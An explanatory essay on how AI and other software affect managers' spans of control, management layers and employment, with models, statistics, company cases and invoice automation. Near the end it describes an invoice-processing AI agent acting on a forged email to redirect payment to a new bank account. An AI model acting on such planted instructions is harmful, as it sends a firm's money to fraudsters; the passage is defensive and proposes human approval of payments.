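Suppose a firm has N front-line workers and every manager, at every level, has s direct reports. The firm needs N/s managers to supervise the workers, N/s² to supervise those managers, and so on up to the chief executive. The total number of managers, M, is about

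M = N/(s − 1)

A firm with 10,000 workers needs 1,429 managers if each supervises 8 people and 909 if each supervises 12. Widening the span by half removes 36% of the managers and one of the five layers of management. The number of first-line managers falls by a third, from 1,250 to 833, but the number of people who manage other managers falls by 58%, from 179 to 76, because there are fewer managers to supervise and each person supervises more of them. Widening the span removes the most managers when the span is narrow. Going from 4 to 5 removes 833 managers, while going from 20 to 21 removes only 26.

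In real firms, spans vary by level. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* found that the cheapest structure usually has wider spans lower down. If first-line managers have 12 reports and everyone above them has 6, the firm needs about 1,000 managers instead of 909. The formula also holds the number of workers fixed. If software does the work of a fifth of them, the firm needs a fifth fewer managers even if spans stay the same.

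### Why spans are limited

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, explained the role of managers in terms of knowledge. Workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest up to someone who knows more. Training everyone to solve every problem would be wasteful if most workers rarely met the hard ones. Alfred Sloan of General Motors described his job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions" (quoted in Ide and Talamàs, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*).

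Suppose each worker meets one problem per unit of time and solves a share F of them alone. Each problem passed up costs the manager h units of time. A team of s workers then takes up s × h × (1 − F) of the manager's time, and the manager has one unit to give, so the widest possible span is

s = 1/(h(1 − F))

If h is 0.2 and workers solve half their problems, the span is 10. If an AI assistant helps them solve three-quarters, the span rises to 20, and a firm with 10,000 workers needs 526 managers instead of 1,111. But if managers also have to check what the assistant contributed to each hard case, and h doubles to 0.4, the span falls back to 10 and the firm again needs 1,111 managers.

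### Information technology and communication technology

F and h also depend on each other, because a firm decides how much its workers need to know. In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013) used this to explain why computers seem to have opposite effects on different jobs. A century ago, an ambassador could decide matters of war and peace because asking the government at home took too long, but faster communication ended that independence. Nurses, by contrast, can now diagnose many complaints that used to need a doctor, because information is now easy to look up.

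In their model, information technology makes it easier for workers to know things, so they solve more problems themselves, ask fewer questions, and the span widens. Communication technology makes it easier to ask, so firms train workers less and let managers make more of the decisions. The span can then widen, narrow or stay the same. For example, suppose h, the manager's time per question, is 0.2 and workers solve 75% of their problems, which gives a span of 20. If h halves and the firm cuts training so that workers solve only 50%, the span is still 20. If they solve only 40%, it falls to 17.

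Bloom and colleagues tested this on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006 they asked plant managers how many people they supervised directly and which decisions they could make without headquarters, then matched the answers to records of the firms' software. Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with enterprise resource planning systems, which combine data on orders, stocks, staff and finance. Where production workers had computer-aided design and manufacturing tools, they had more say over their tasks and pace, and their managers supervised more people directly. Internal networks, a communication technology, were associated with less autonomy for plant managers. They were also associated with less autonomy for workers and fewer people supervised per manager, but these results were not statistically significant.

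A 60% increase in the use of design and manufacturing tools was associated with a span of control only 0.4% wider, equivalent to going from 10 reports per manager to 10.04. The difference was small partly because few plants had these tools.

The evidence of cause and effect is better for autonomy than for spans of control. Firms far from Walldorf, the German town where the software company SAP started, were less likely to have enterprise resource planning and gave their plant managers less autonomy. Distance from Walldorf is unlikely to affect how much a firm delegates except through its use of this software. The researchers had no similar test for spans of control.

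Today's AI can serve as information technology, as when a model answers a claims handler's question about a policy, or as communication technology, as when it condenses forty messages from the team into a paragraph for the manager. A firm that buys one product for both purposes could see its managers' spans of control widen or narrow.

### When people have to check AI's work

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) extends Garicano's theory to include the work of checking AI output. The firm in the model has workers and experts, and the experts represent middle managers. Because AI mistakes look like correct answers, the firm has someone check every piece of AI work, and that person must know enough to spot mistakes. Xu and colleagues also assume that finding and fixing an AI mistake takes longer than doing the task by hand.

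They study four uses of AI: doing workers' tasks, helping workers solve harder problems, answering workers' questions in place of an expert, and helping experts answer faster. In every case, the span of control first narrows and later widens as AI improves. But the number of experts can change quite differently, as two of the uses show.

The table shows what happens to a firm that needs 1,000 workers without AI when AI does part of their tasks. The calculations use the wages and checking times from the paper's illustrations and an error rate of 10%.

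| Share of tasks AI does | Workers | Experts | Workers per expert | Share of problems workers can solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 297 | 3.4 | 41% |
| 40% | 792 | 244 | 3.3 | 51% |
| 80% | 584 | 100 | 5.8 | 80% |

When AI does 40% of the tasks, the firm saves the time of 400 workers but needs 192 to check and correct the results. It employs fewer experts, but the span narrows slightly because the number of workers falls faster. When AI does 80%, the workers who check it must know at least as much as it does. These workers rarely have to ask for help, so the number of experts falls sharply. If AI became still more capable and made few mistakes, the firm would need no experts.

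A firm can need more experts when AI helps them answer questions faster. Suppose an answer takes 0.8 units of an expert's time. At the same wages, 1,000 workers need 280 experts. If AI cuts the time per answer to 0.6 units, including any corrections, the firm hires workers who know less. They solve 49% of their problems instead of 65%, and the extra questions raise the number of experts to 308. The number falls only when AI cuts the time per answer much further, reaching 168 when an answer takes 0.2 units.

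Xu and colleagues conclude that firms which remove managers because they expect better AI may create bottlenecks in handling exceptions and checking quality. That conclusion depends on how quickly a firm can change its workforce. The number of experts rises in the second example only because the firm replaces its workers with less knowledgeable ones, which could take years of hiring. Until then, the experts answer faster and could supervise more people. The model also requires a person to check every AI output. A firm that checked only a sample would need less labour but let some mistakes through.

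### Decisions that need a person

If workers with AI could solve nearly every problem, Garicano's formula would give an enormous span. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, argues that some decisions will still take up a manager's time. In a newsroom, AI can draft routine stories, but an editor still has to decide whether to print a contested one. Farach, who works at Microsoft, writes the manager's time per worker as

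c = f + (c₀ − f)/(1 + K)

where c₀ is the time each worker takes up without AI, K is the amount of AI the firm has, and f is a minimum that AI cannot reduce. The span is 1/c. (The full model also has a term for how effective AI is, which is 1 here.)

With Farach's illustrative values, c₀ = 0.3 and f = 0.06, a manager can supervise 3.3 workers without AI and 12 when K is 9. The span never exceeds 16.7 however much AI the firm buys, so a firm with 10,000 workers needs at least 638 managers. Without the minimum, the span would be 33 when K is 9 and would keep growing as K rises.

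The number of workers a manager can supervise is limited only if the decisions left to the manager increase with the number of workers. An editor who must approve something for each reporter can supervise only so many reporters, but there is no such limit if the editor just makes a few big decisions for the whole paper, because adding a reporter doesn't create more of those decisions.

Farach assumed the value of the minimum, f, instead of measuring it. The main evidence that such a minimum exists is a 2026 test of AI models on choices in software and research projects. The models chose correctly 62% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, and 21% when it would appear only after much more work. The test did not measure how well people would have chosen, and training improved the models' results, so the minimum may shrink. A minimum set by law could last longer. If the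 law requires a person to decide whether to close a courier's account, that decision takes some human time however good the software becomes.

In the model, if the size of each manager's team is proportional to the number of people they can supervise, the managers with the lowest f end up with the largest teams and the highest pay. In Farach's illustration, a manager who needs half as much time per worker as a colleague eventually earns 57% more. If everyone has the same f, managers who are good at using AI earn more at first, but the others catch up.

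### AI as a worker or as a manager

Ide and Talamàs model a whole economy in which people change roles as AI arrives. The AI consists of identical agents that can each do whatever a person with a given level of knowledge can do. Depending on that level, firms use the agents mainly as workers or as problem solvers, who handle what workers can't.

In one illustration, people's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and someone at 0.6 can solve 60% of problems alone. Each question takes half a unit of a problem solver's time. Without AI, the least knowledgeable 76% of people are workers and the other 24% are problem solvers. Firms use an AI at 0.425, which knows less than many workers, for routine work. Nobody who knows more than the AI remains a worker, so the share of people who are workers falls to 42.5% or less, and the number of human problem solvers rises. An AI at 0.85 has the opposite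 effect. Nobody who knows less than the AI remains a problem solver, so the share of people in that role falls to 15% or less, and the others move to routine work.

With the more knowledgeable AI, everyone who remains a problem solver also gets a larger team. With the less knowledgeable AI, the least knowledgeable problem solvers get larger teams, but the best get smaller ones because they now supervise AI agents that know less than their former staff and need help more often.

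These results rest on strong assumptions. The AI makes no mistakes on problems within its knowledge, so nobody has to check it. Computing power is plentiful, but there is always more work than people and AI can do, so nobody loses a job. When Ide and Talamàs drop the second assumption, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, although the most knowledgeable people still work in a hierarchy and solve the problems the AI can't. If AI may only give advice, the least knowledgeable people gain most, but the economy produces less than with AI agents that work alone.

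In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) instead ask which jobs a firm should give to AI to minimise its costs, including the cost of risk. In their model, AI reduces the number of layers if any firm with more layers than it would choose using people alone can remove one without raising its costs. This condition comes close to assuming the result. The model is more useful as a reminder of costs that the others leave out, such as the damage to a firm's reputation when AI fails.

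### Managers who prevent shirking

The models described so far assume that workers do their best and ask for help only when they need it. In another group of models, managers exist because some workers would shirk if nobody checked.

A supervisor who watches one of s workers at a time, chosen at random, catches a worker who shirks with probability 1/s. Suppose shirking is worth 100 to the worker, and getting caught means losing a job worth 1,000 more than the next best one. The expected loss is 1,000/s, so workers shirk once the span s exceeds 10. Software that doubles the chance of catching them would allow a span of 20. The firm could instead keep the span at 10 and cut pay until the job is worth only 500 more than the next best one. Cheaper monitoring can therefore lower wages even if the firm keeps all its managers.

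*Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (Calvo and Wellisz, 1978) showed that how large a firm can grow depends on whether workers know when they are being watched. If they know, they can work hard only at those times, and the effort lost at each level of the hierarchy limits the firm's size. For example, if each level delivered only 90% of the effort that the level above wanted, five levels would deliver 59%. If workers can't tell when they are being watched, the number of levels doesn't limit the firm's size. A scanner that logs every item leaves no unwatched time, so it should have a similar effect to supervision that workers can't predict.

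In Rauh's *The O-ring theory of the firm*, firms that can monitor each person's output tend to be large, with low pay and weak incentives. Shirking limits a firm's size only when the firm can measure the team's total output but not each person's.

In these models, monitoring software replaces managers directly because it does the work they were hired to do. Following up its alerts would preserve few of their jobs. In the earlier example, a rule flags 135 of 1,000 workers. A half-hour conversation with each flagged worker would take 68 hours in total, less than one working week for two supervisors, whereas those 1,000 workers would have 125 supervisors at a span of 8.

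Most managers both monitor workers and help them solve problems. A warehouse supervisor who spends the day looking for slow pickers is closer to the manager in the shirking models, and a law firm partner who answers associates' questions is closer to the one in Garicano's. Software that counts and times work should therefore remove more supervisors in the warehouse than in the law firm, where it can't easily measure the quality of an hour's work.

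### Predictions that data could tell apart

Nearly all these models predict wider spans of control at some point, so a study that found wider spans in firms with AI would support most of the models at once. To tell the models apart, researchers need to look at what else changes.

| Explanation | Span of control | What else should change |
|---|---|---|
| Workers can find answers themselves | Widens | Workers decide more and ask fewer questions |
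| Workers can ask managers more cheaply | Could widen or narrow | Workers decide less and ask more questions |
| People must check AI's work (Xu and colleagues) | Narrows, then widens | New workers need more knowledge where AI does their tasks, and less where it helps them or their experts |
| Some decisions need a person (Farach) | Widens, then levels off | Managers' decision time per worker stops falling |
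| AI knows less than problem solvers (Ide and Talamàs) | Wider for some, narrower for others | More people solve problems |
| AI knows as much as problem solvers (Ide and Talamàs) | Widens | Fewer people solve problems |
| Software catches shirking | Widens where it can measure individual work | Pay falls towards what workers could earn elsewhere |

The knowledge and shirking explanations can both produce the same wide span of control, and the best way to tell them apart is to count the questions workers bring to their managers. If an assistant helps workers solve their own problems, managers should receive fewer questions per worker. If software only catches shirking, questions per worker should stay the same, while managers spend less time checking on people. Help-desk tickets and chat logs could be better evidence of this than a survey.

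Bloom and colleagues similarly tried to test the knowledge theory against other explanations. If managers exist mainly to coordinate departments, information technology and communication technology should both move decisions down, by letting departments coordinate without headquarters. If headquarters delegates only because it lacks information, both should move decisions up. In their data, the two technologies had opposite effects on plant managers' autonomy, as the knowledge theory predicts. But they studied planning systems and networks in factories, not software that monitors individuals.

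Xu and colleagues' prediction is the hardest to test, because a narrower span of control could mean that AI is at an early stage and a wider one that it is at a late stage. Researchers would need to measure how good AI is at the firm's work without inferring it from the span. They could also compare departments of one firm that use the same AI differently. If the prediction is right, departments where AI does the tasks will start hiring more knowledgeable juniors, and departments where it only advises will hire less knowledgeable ones.

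To test Farach's explanation, researchers would have to record how much time per worker managers spend on important decisions, before and after AI takes over routine coordination. They would also have to account for firms giving the hardest decisions to their best managers, which would make AI seem to save those managers less time than it does.

Counting managers in payroll records could mislead even with a good comparison group. In Ide and Talamàs's model, many of the new problem solvers supervise only AI agents. Payroll records would list them as employees with no direct reports, so a firm could seem to have lost managers even though more of its people were doing managers' work.

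## What has happened to managerial jobs

The official count of American managers has not begun to fall, though it should have by now if AI had let employers manage with far fewer of them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey*, based on household interviews, counts 21.2 million people in management occupations in the third quarter of 2026, or 13.0% of everyone in work, the same share as in 2023.

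| Period | In management occupations | All in work | Managers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20.9 million | 161.0 million | 13.0% |
| 2024 | 20.7 million | 161.3 million | 12.8% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 20.9 million | 163.7 million | 12.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 21.2 million | 163.0 million | 13.0% |

The bureau updates its population estimates every January and doesn't adjust these figures for the seasons, so differences of a fifth of a percentage point mean little. The safest reading is that the share has been flat.

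Managerial employment has risen over a longer period. FRED's *Employed full time* (2026) covers only full-time employees, which leaves out most people who run their own businesses. The number in management occupations grew 57%, from 9.95 million in 2000 to 15.59 million in 2025, while total employment grew by about a fifth. The ratio of full-time managers to total employment therefore rose by nearly a third, though changes in occupational classification may account for part of the increase. The number of full-time managers peaked at 15.76 million in 2023 and was about 1% lower in 2025.

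Statistics offices in the EU use an international classification that counts far fewer people as managers than the American one does, so a gap between the American and European shares would reflect differences in definitions more than differences between firms. Most research on AI and managers' jobs is also about American companies.

### What job titles hide

The official category is a poor measure of how many people supervise others. It includes farmers who run their own farms and product managers with no staff. It leaves out first-line supervisors, such as kitchen shift leaders, whom the bureau counts with the workers they oversee. *The Manager Mass Exodus*, a report by the payroll company Gusto, points out that most labour market data do not identify people managers.

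Business Report's *Where did all the supervisors go?* summarises a Washington Post analysis of census data, which found that white-collar management jobs have kept growing while the number of foremen, team leads and other traditional supervisors has fallen since about 2000. Employers have also renamed many supervisors "managers", often without changing their pay or responsibilities much. They do this partly to make junior jobs more attractive and partly to avoid paying overtime. American employers normally owe time and a half after 40 hours a week, but not to salaried managers whose pay and duties meet certain tests. Someone on $20 an hour who works 50 hours in a week is due $300 for the extra ten hours, while an assistant manager on a weekly salary of $800 may be due no overtime.

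Renaming jobs could hide a fall in supervision, or make firms look as if they were cutting more supervisors than they are.

Data on individual companies do show a fall in managerial jobs. Allwork.Space's *Management jobs are disappearing as companies push for cost cuts* (2024) reports an analysis by Live Data Technologies, an employment data firm, which found that American public companies employed about 6% fewer middle managers than at the peak of pandemic hiring. AEEN's *The trend towards delayering to gain agility* gives the firm's later figure for managerial positions, a fall of 6.1% between May 2022 and May 2025. If both figures describe the same group, nearly all the decline had happened by the end of 2024. Middle managers also made up 32% of layoffs in 2023, up from 20% in 2019.

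The official count of full-time managers rose by 4.5% between 2022 and 2025, which could be consistent with the reported 6% cut at public companies. Public companies employ about a quarter of American workers. If they also employ a quarter of managers, the cut would reduce the national total by only 1.5%, and an 8% increase at other employers would produce the overall rise. Some managers who lost jobs at large companies probably found similar ones at smaller firms.

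### Firms that adopted AI

National totals can't show whether firms that use AI changed their management differently from firms that don't. Several research teams have used online résumés to try to find out.

*Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) estimates how many layers each American public company had, using the job moves its employees reported. If many people move from job A to job B and hardly anyone moves back, B probably ranks above A. If people move in both directions, the two jobs probably belong to the same layer. At the investment bank Jefferies, the method correctly ranked analysts, associates, directors and presidents.

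Ewens and Giroud's data cover more than 3,100 firms from 2016 to 2023. They measured AI adoption by the share of a firm's job advertisements that asked for AI skills, then checked whether the same firm lost layers as that share rose. They estimate that a firm whose share went from nothing to 5% would have about 3% fewer layers, or 0.3 of a layer in a firm with ten, but the data are consistent with anything from a 6% reduction to no change. All four of their measures of AI adoption gave a reduction, each significant only at the 10% level. They call the tests under-powered because the number of layers in a firm changes little from year to year.

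Other events had effects of a similar size. The number of layers at drug companies rose 2.5% to 4% after the Covid-19 pandemic began, when demand and complexity both jumped. The count of layers depends heavily on the data. The October 2025 version of the paper, which covered seven million employees, found an average of ten layers per firm, while a revised version by Ewens and Giroud, which covered 18.1 million, found six. Both versions found that firms became flatter after adopting AI.

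In *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2022) studied the period from 2010 to 2018, leaving out technology firms to focus on companies that use AI instead of selling it. They identified AI specialists from the skills, patents and publications on people's résumés, and compared growth in the specialists' share of staff with changes in the seniority of the workforce. At firms where that growth was one standard deviation larger, the share of junior staff rose by 1.6 percentage points, and the shares of middle and senior managers each fell by about 0.8 points. Middle managers and team leads made up about 20% of staff, so the fall in their share is small but not trivial.

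These results held with and without controls for a firm's size, finances, industry and location. A firm's hierarchy in 2010 did not predict how much it later invested in AI, which makes it less likely that the results arose simply because flat firms were more inclined to invest in AI.

A smaller share of managers doesn't have to mean fewer managers, though. In earlier work the same researchers found that firms investing in AI grew. If a firm grows from 10,000 staff to 11,000 while its share of middle managers falls from 20% to 19.2%, the number of middle managers rises from 2,000 to 2,112. The researchers' "junior" group also includes experienced specialists who supervise nobody, so a bank that hires 200 data scientists would seem flatter even if it kept every manager.

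Both studies are also limited as evidence about current AI, because advertisements and résumés that mention AI skills identify firms building their own machine-learning systems. A company that buys an AI assistant for its managers might need no AI specialists, so it would look like a firm without AI in these data.

### Robots and collaboration software

Studies of other technologies have found larger or clearer effects on managers. Gulati, Marchetti and Puranam (2026), in *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*, examined tools such as Jira and Smartsheet, which let a team see who is doing what and by when. They combined over 20 million online profiles with 26 million job listings from 3,017 public firms between 2010 and 2019, and compared firms before and after they adopted the tools with firms that had not adopted them.

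Managers' share of staff fell by 3.2% after firms adopted the software, which would take a firm from 15% managers to about 14.5%. Adopters hired fewer managers per non-manager, and their advertisements for other staff used 5% to 7% more words associated with working independently. Gulati and colleagues conclude that the software reduced workers' need for supervision rather than letting each manager supervise more closely, because closer supervision would have given firms no reason to look for independent people.

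The number of managers, the number of layers and the span of control measure different things. Two firms could each have ten people, five of them managers, yet one might have a long chain of command and the other a single boss over four team leaders. Ewens and Giroud would record a difference between these firms, although the count of managers would be the same.

The biggest measured effect comes from Canadian businesses, including factories, that bought robots. *The Robot Revolution* (Dixon, Hong and Wu, 2021) used customs records of robot imports that Statistics Canada had linked to 3,085 businesses, a little over half of which seemed to use the robots in production. An earlier version, *The Employment Consequences of Robots* (Dixon, 2020), reports the details. Doubling a firm's stock of robots was associated with about 5% fewer managers and slightly more other staff. By 2005, firms that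 adopted robots had half as many managers as in 2001, while other firms had 95% as many. Adopters hired fewer managers, more managers left, and those who stayed supervised more people.

Dixon and colleagues found no sign that firms that adopted robots cared more about cutting labour costs than other firms did, though adopters had come to care more about quality. They argue that robots make fewer mistakes than people and don't cheat on quotas, so supervisors have less to check. Decisions about training and technology also moved away from managers, some to workers and some to owners or headquarters. Results were similar when the researchers compared adopters only with firms of similar size in the same industry, province and year. But firms chose when to buy robots, and some may have reorganised their management at the same time for other reasons. The survey data on managers also end in 2006,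 when robots were factory machines that could not do office work such as drafting reports.

### How many people each manager supervises

Figures on how many people each manager oversees suggest a much bigger change than these studies do. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The megamanager era*, reports that the average American manager has 12 direct reports, nearly double the number in 2013, when Gallup began tracking it. Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* (2025) cites Gusto's finding that 8,500 small businesses had nearly six individual contributors per manager, up from a little over three in 2019. Becker's Hospital Review's *Big companies shrink manager, executive ranks* reports, citing the research and advisory firm Gartner, that managers oversee nearly three times as many people as they did in 2017.

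Much of the disagreement comes from what each organisation counted. Gusto's customers are small firms, and a manager in a firm with eight employees can't have 12 direct reports. Gusto also counts only individual contributors (people who manage nobody) per manager, whereas Gallup counts all direct reports, including those who are managers. A firm with an owner, five team leaders and 30 other workers has five individual contributors per manager but an average of 5.8 direct reports.

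A few very large teams can also raise the average. If nine managers have six reports each and a tenth has 66, the average is 12, though no manager has a team of that size. Meta's AI engineering division has about 50 employees per manager, according to Lichtenberg, and a handful of such units could raise a company's average a good deal.

Gartner's and Gallup's figures can't describe the same managers. Gallup's average span would have been a little over six in 2013. If it had tripled since 2017 to reach 12 now, it would have been four in 2017. Spans would then have shrunk by a third in four years, and nobody reported such a decline at the time. Gartner's figure may refer to its corporate clients or use a broader definition of whom a manager oversees.

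Official statistics do not show an increase on this scale. With 6.7 non-managers for each person in a management occupation, the formula in the previous section implies an average span of 7.7, almost the same as in 2023. If spans had tripled across the economy since 2017, employers would need roughly a third as many managers for the same staff. Instead, the number of full-time managers rose by 18% between 2017 and 2025. Spans could have widened among people who actually supervise others while the number of people with management titles but no one to supervise grew, but the change in titles would have to be very large to hide a tripling.

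Gusto's economist told Axios that small firms widened managers' spans mostly without dismissing managers. When one left, the firm gave the team to another manager instead of hiring a replacement.

### Gartner's forecast

*Middle Managers Are Getting Laid Off* reports an October 2024 Gartner forecast that, through 2026, 20% of organisations would use AI to flatten their structure and would eliminate more than half of their middle management positions. If those organisations were of average size and each cut half of its middle managers, the total number of middle managers would fall by 10%. The forecast has since circulated, wrongly, as a prediction that half of all middle managers would go.

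The number of middle managers has not fallen by even 10%. If half of the people in management occupations are middle managers, a 10% fall would be about a million people, but the number in management occupations rose by 285,000 in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The closest to such a fall is the 6.1% decline in Live Data's figures, and more than two of the three years it covers were before the forecast.

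Many organisations have cut management layers, but on a smaller scale. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*, reports that 41% of employees in a survey of 15,000 by the consulting firm Korn Ferry said their company had trimmed management layers the previous year. That is more than a fifth, but it is a share of employees rather than companies, and large companies employ more people. Employees could also answer yes if their company had removed a single vice-president. The survey doesn't show how many of these companies used AI to cut layers, so the first half of the forecast remains hard to check. None of the data on managers' jobs supports the second half, that such companies would lose most of their middle managers.

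### Amazon, Meta and Citigroup

All three companies started cutting layers of management before AI agents could do much of a manager's work, though news reports often give them as examples of AI removing managers.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in September 2024 to raise the ratio of individual contributors to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. He blamed layers of managers for slow decisions and for meetings to prepare for other meetings. If the number of other staff stayed the same, meeting the target would mean 13% fewer managers, though Amazon could also meet it by moving managers into jobs without direct reports. In 2026 the company announced it would cut 16,000 corporate jobs, not all of them managers', to remove layers of bureaucracy and "increase ownership", according to QOSHE's *White-collar payrolls have now contracted for 31 straight months* (2026).

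*AI is already upending the corporate org chart* (Nolan, 2025) lists Amazon, the drug company Moderna and the consulting firm McKinsey among firms that AI is making flatter. But Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2025 that a round of 14,000 cuts was not really driven by AI, at least not yet, and attributed the cuts to culture. Executives have reasons to play down AI in front of anxious employees, and those who sell AI services have reasons to play it up. Neither kind of statement is therefore strong evidence, and the date of the 2024 target is a better guide.

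Meta's flattening dates to March 2023, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced 10,000 job cuts, four months after a round of 11,000. He said the company would remove layers and ask many managers to become individual contributors, and he mentioned higher interest rates among the reasons to run a leaner company. At the time, Meta generally wanted managers to have no more than ten direct reports. Three years later it created the division with 50 employees per manager. The division had that ratio from the start, so it isn't an example of software replacing managers, but it does suggest how far the company's idea of a reasonable span has moved. Goldman also lists Citigroup, which began cutting its management layers from 13 to eight in 2023.

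Large companies were removing layers of management long before algorithmic management. Ewens and Giroud describe earlier research that also found flattening, using a consulting firm's surveys of about 300 American firms between 1986 and 1999.

### Other reasons to cut managers

Over-hiring during the pandemic best fits the timing of the cuts. The number of full-time managers in the United States rose by 13% in the two years to 2023, then fell by 1.4% in 2024. Many companies said they cut managers because they had over-hired. In a Harris Poll reported in *Middle Managers Are Getting Laid Off*, others named economic pressure or a wish for faster, more efficient work.

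By 2025 there were about 5% fewer full-time managers than if their numbers had kept growing at the pace of 2012 to 2019. Total employment has fallen short of its own earlier trend by about the same proportion, so slower growth in the workforce is enough to explain the shortfall without a shift to AI.

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and advertisements for middle managers peaked the next month. By late 2025 the number of advertisements had fallen by about 42%, according to figures from the data firm Revelio Labs reported in Quartz. ChatGPT was not released until November 2022, so AI assistants can't have started the decline. They may have prolonged it, since the Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024 and advertisements had still not recovered more than a year later. Firms that have learned to manage with fewer layers might also see no reason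 to add them back, whatever led them to make the cuts.

AI can also lead companies to cut managers even when it does none of their work. Axios suggests that large technology companies are cutting managers partly to save money while they spend heavily on AI. Unlike when software replaces a manager, somebody else still has to do the work.

Researchers could separate these causes by comparing departments that received AI tools at different times within the same company, much as the study of Restaurant Guard compared restaurants. If over-hiring or interest rates alone were responsible, departments with and without the tools would lose managers at the same rate.

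### What wider spans do to managers and their teams

If a manager spends two hours a week on each employee, going from six employees to 12 takes another 12 hours. Software would have to save that much time on scheduling, written reports and other administration for everybody to get as much attention as before. Few studies have measured whether it does, and most of the evidence is opinion. In a Gartner survey, 75% of human resources leaders thought managers were overwhelmed by their growing responsibilities. Becker's Hospital Review cites a LinkedIn survey in which about 30% of workers felt their bosses were too overwhelmed to support them adequately. Neither result comes from comparing managers whose teams grew with managers whose teams did not, and workers also complained about busy bosses when teams were smaller.

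Lichtenberg argues that coaching and mentoring are the first things to go when a boss has 12 people instead of six. This is plausible, but he infers it from the size of the team and gives no measurements of mentoring before and after. He also quotes the MIT researcher Neil Thompson, whose work suggests that the outcome depends on which part of a job software takes over. Handing over paperwork gives a manager more time for the skilled part of the job, unless the firm uses up that time by doubling the team, in which case the manager loses the skilled part as well.

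Evidence on output is indirect, because it concerns the number of management layers instead of how many people each manager supervises. Ewens and Giroud compared firms of similar size in the same industry and year. A firm with twice as many layers had a return on assets about 1.6 percentage points higher, but it spent more on overheads and had roughly $119,000 less revenue per employee, against an average of $586,000. The revised version of their paper adds that flatter firms coped better with Covid-19. These are correlations, as Ewens and Giroud stress, and profitable firms may just be able to afford more managers. The results still give companies reason to doubt that removing a layer will automatically raise profits.

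Employees of firms with more layers also stayed longer and won more internal promotions. Fewer management jobs mean fewer promotions almost by definition. If the earlier firm with 10,000 front-line workers fills every first-line management job from within and each manager stays five years, it promotes 250 workers a year (2.5%) with a span of 8, but 167 (1.7%) with a span of 12. A worker who might have waited 40 years for a management job would then wait 60, so for most people the realistic routes to higher pay would be a specialist job or another employer.

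## How back-office work is automated

Firms have processed invoices and insurance claims with scripts that repeat fixed steps, models that read documents, and AI agents that manage a whole case, including its correspondence. These tools differ most in how they handle exceptions, which are cases that the software can't finish and passes to a person.

### One invoice, three kinds of software

Suppose a hotel orders 100 chairs at £40 each and the supplier emails an invoice. Without automation, a clerk types the details into the accounting system, then compares the invoice with the hotel's order and its record of what arrived. Accountants call this a three-way match. If everything agrees, the clerk schedules the payment. Insurance claims are handled in a similar way. Somebody enters the details of the loss and compares them with the policy and the evidence.

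Robotic process automation uses a software script to reproduce a clerk's clicks and keystrokes. The script might open a folder, copy the total from a set place on a supplier's invoice and paste it into a particular field. Because it works through the same screens as the staff, the firm can keep its old systems. But if the supplier moves the total to another part of the page, the script may stop or, worse, copy the wrong number.

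Document-reading models learn from many examples what a total or a due date looks like, so they can find it in an unfamiliar layout. They usually attach a confidence score to each item, and the firm sets the score below which an invoice goes to a clerk. A model that reads each item correctly 99% of the time will get all the items right on about 90% of ten-item invoices. Raising the threshold catches more of the mistakes but also sends staff more invoices that the model read correctly.

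An AI agent can choose its next step based on what it finds. If a supplier bills a hotel for 110 chairs, the agent could look up the delivery, see that 100 arrived, and ask for a corrected invoice.

| Exception | Script | Document-reading model | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier changes its layout | Stops, or copies the wrong number | Usually reads it | Usually reads it |
| The total is blurred | Stops | Passes it to a clerk | Asks the supplier for a clearer copy |
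| The invoice is for 110 chairs, not 100 | Passes it to a clerk if it has a rule for this | Reads "110", but another program or a clerk has to compare it with the order | Checks the delivery and writes to the supplier |
| The supplier insists that 110 arrived | Leaves it to a clerk | Leaves it to a clerk | Replies, or passes it to a clerk with a summary |

The agent's flexibility also makes its mistakes harder to notice. A script often stops when it meets something unexpected, but an agent may find a plausible reason to carry on. For example, it might act on a forged email asking it to send the money to a new bank account. A firm can reduce the risk by letting the agent write letters without review but requiring a person to approve any change of bank details and any payment above a set amount.

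### Why automating 70% of cases doesn't save 70% of the work

Suppose a firm receives 10,000 invoices a month and a clerk spends six minutes on each, or 1,000 hours. The firm installs software that processes 70% of them with no human help. The other 3,000 are harder and take clerks ten minutes each, or 500 hours. Clerks also check a tenth of the automated invoices, and these 700 checks take three minutes each, or 35 hours. The clerks' work falls from 1,000 hours to 535, or by 46.5%.

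Most of the gap comes from which invoices the software can handle. If the 3,000 hard ones always took ten minutes, the 7,000 easy ones must have averaged only 4.3 minutes, so they were 70% of the invoices but half of the work. In general, the share of hours saved is

1 − [(1 − a)e + aqk]/m

where a is the share of cases the software finishes, e is the minutes each exception takes, q is the share of automated cases that staff check, k is the minutes per check, and m is the average time per case before automation.

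Undetected mistakes reduce the saving further. If the software gets 1% of the 7,000 invoices wrong, a random check of one in ten finds about seven of the 70 errors. If each of the other 63 later takes an hour to correct, the saving falls to about 40%. Clerks make mistakes too, so a fair comparison would count only the errors beyond those clerks would have made.

Now suppose the firm adds an AI agent that resolves half of the exceptions, probably the easier half. If those 1,500 took clerks five minutes each and the rest take 15, the agent removes 125 hours of work. But a clerk who spends three minutes approving each of its answers needs 75 hours, so the saving rises only from 46.5% to 51.5%. Checking only a tenth of the answers would raise it to about 58%, but more errors would go undetected.

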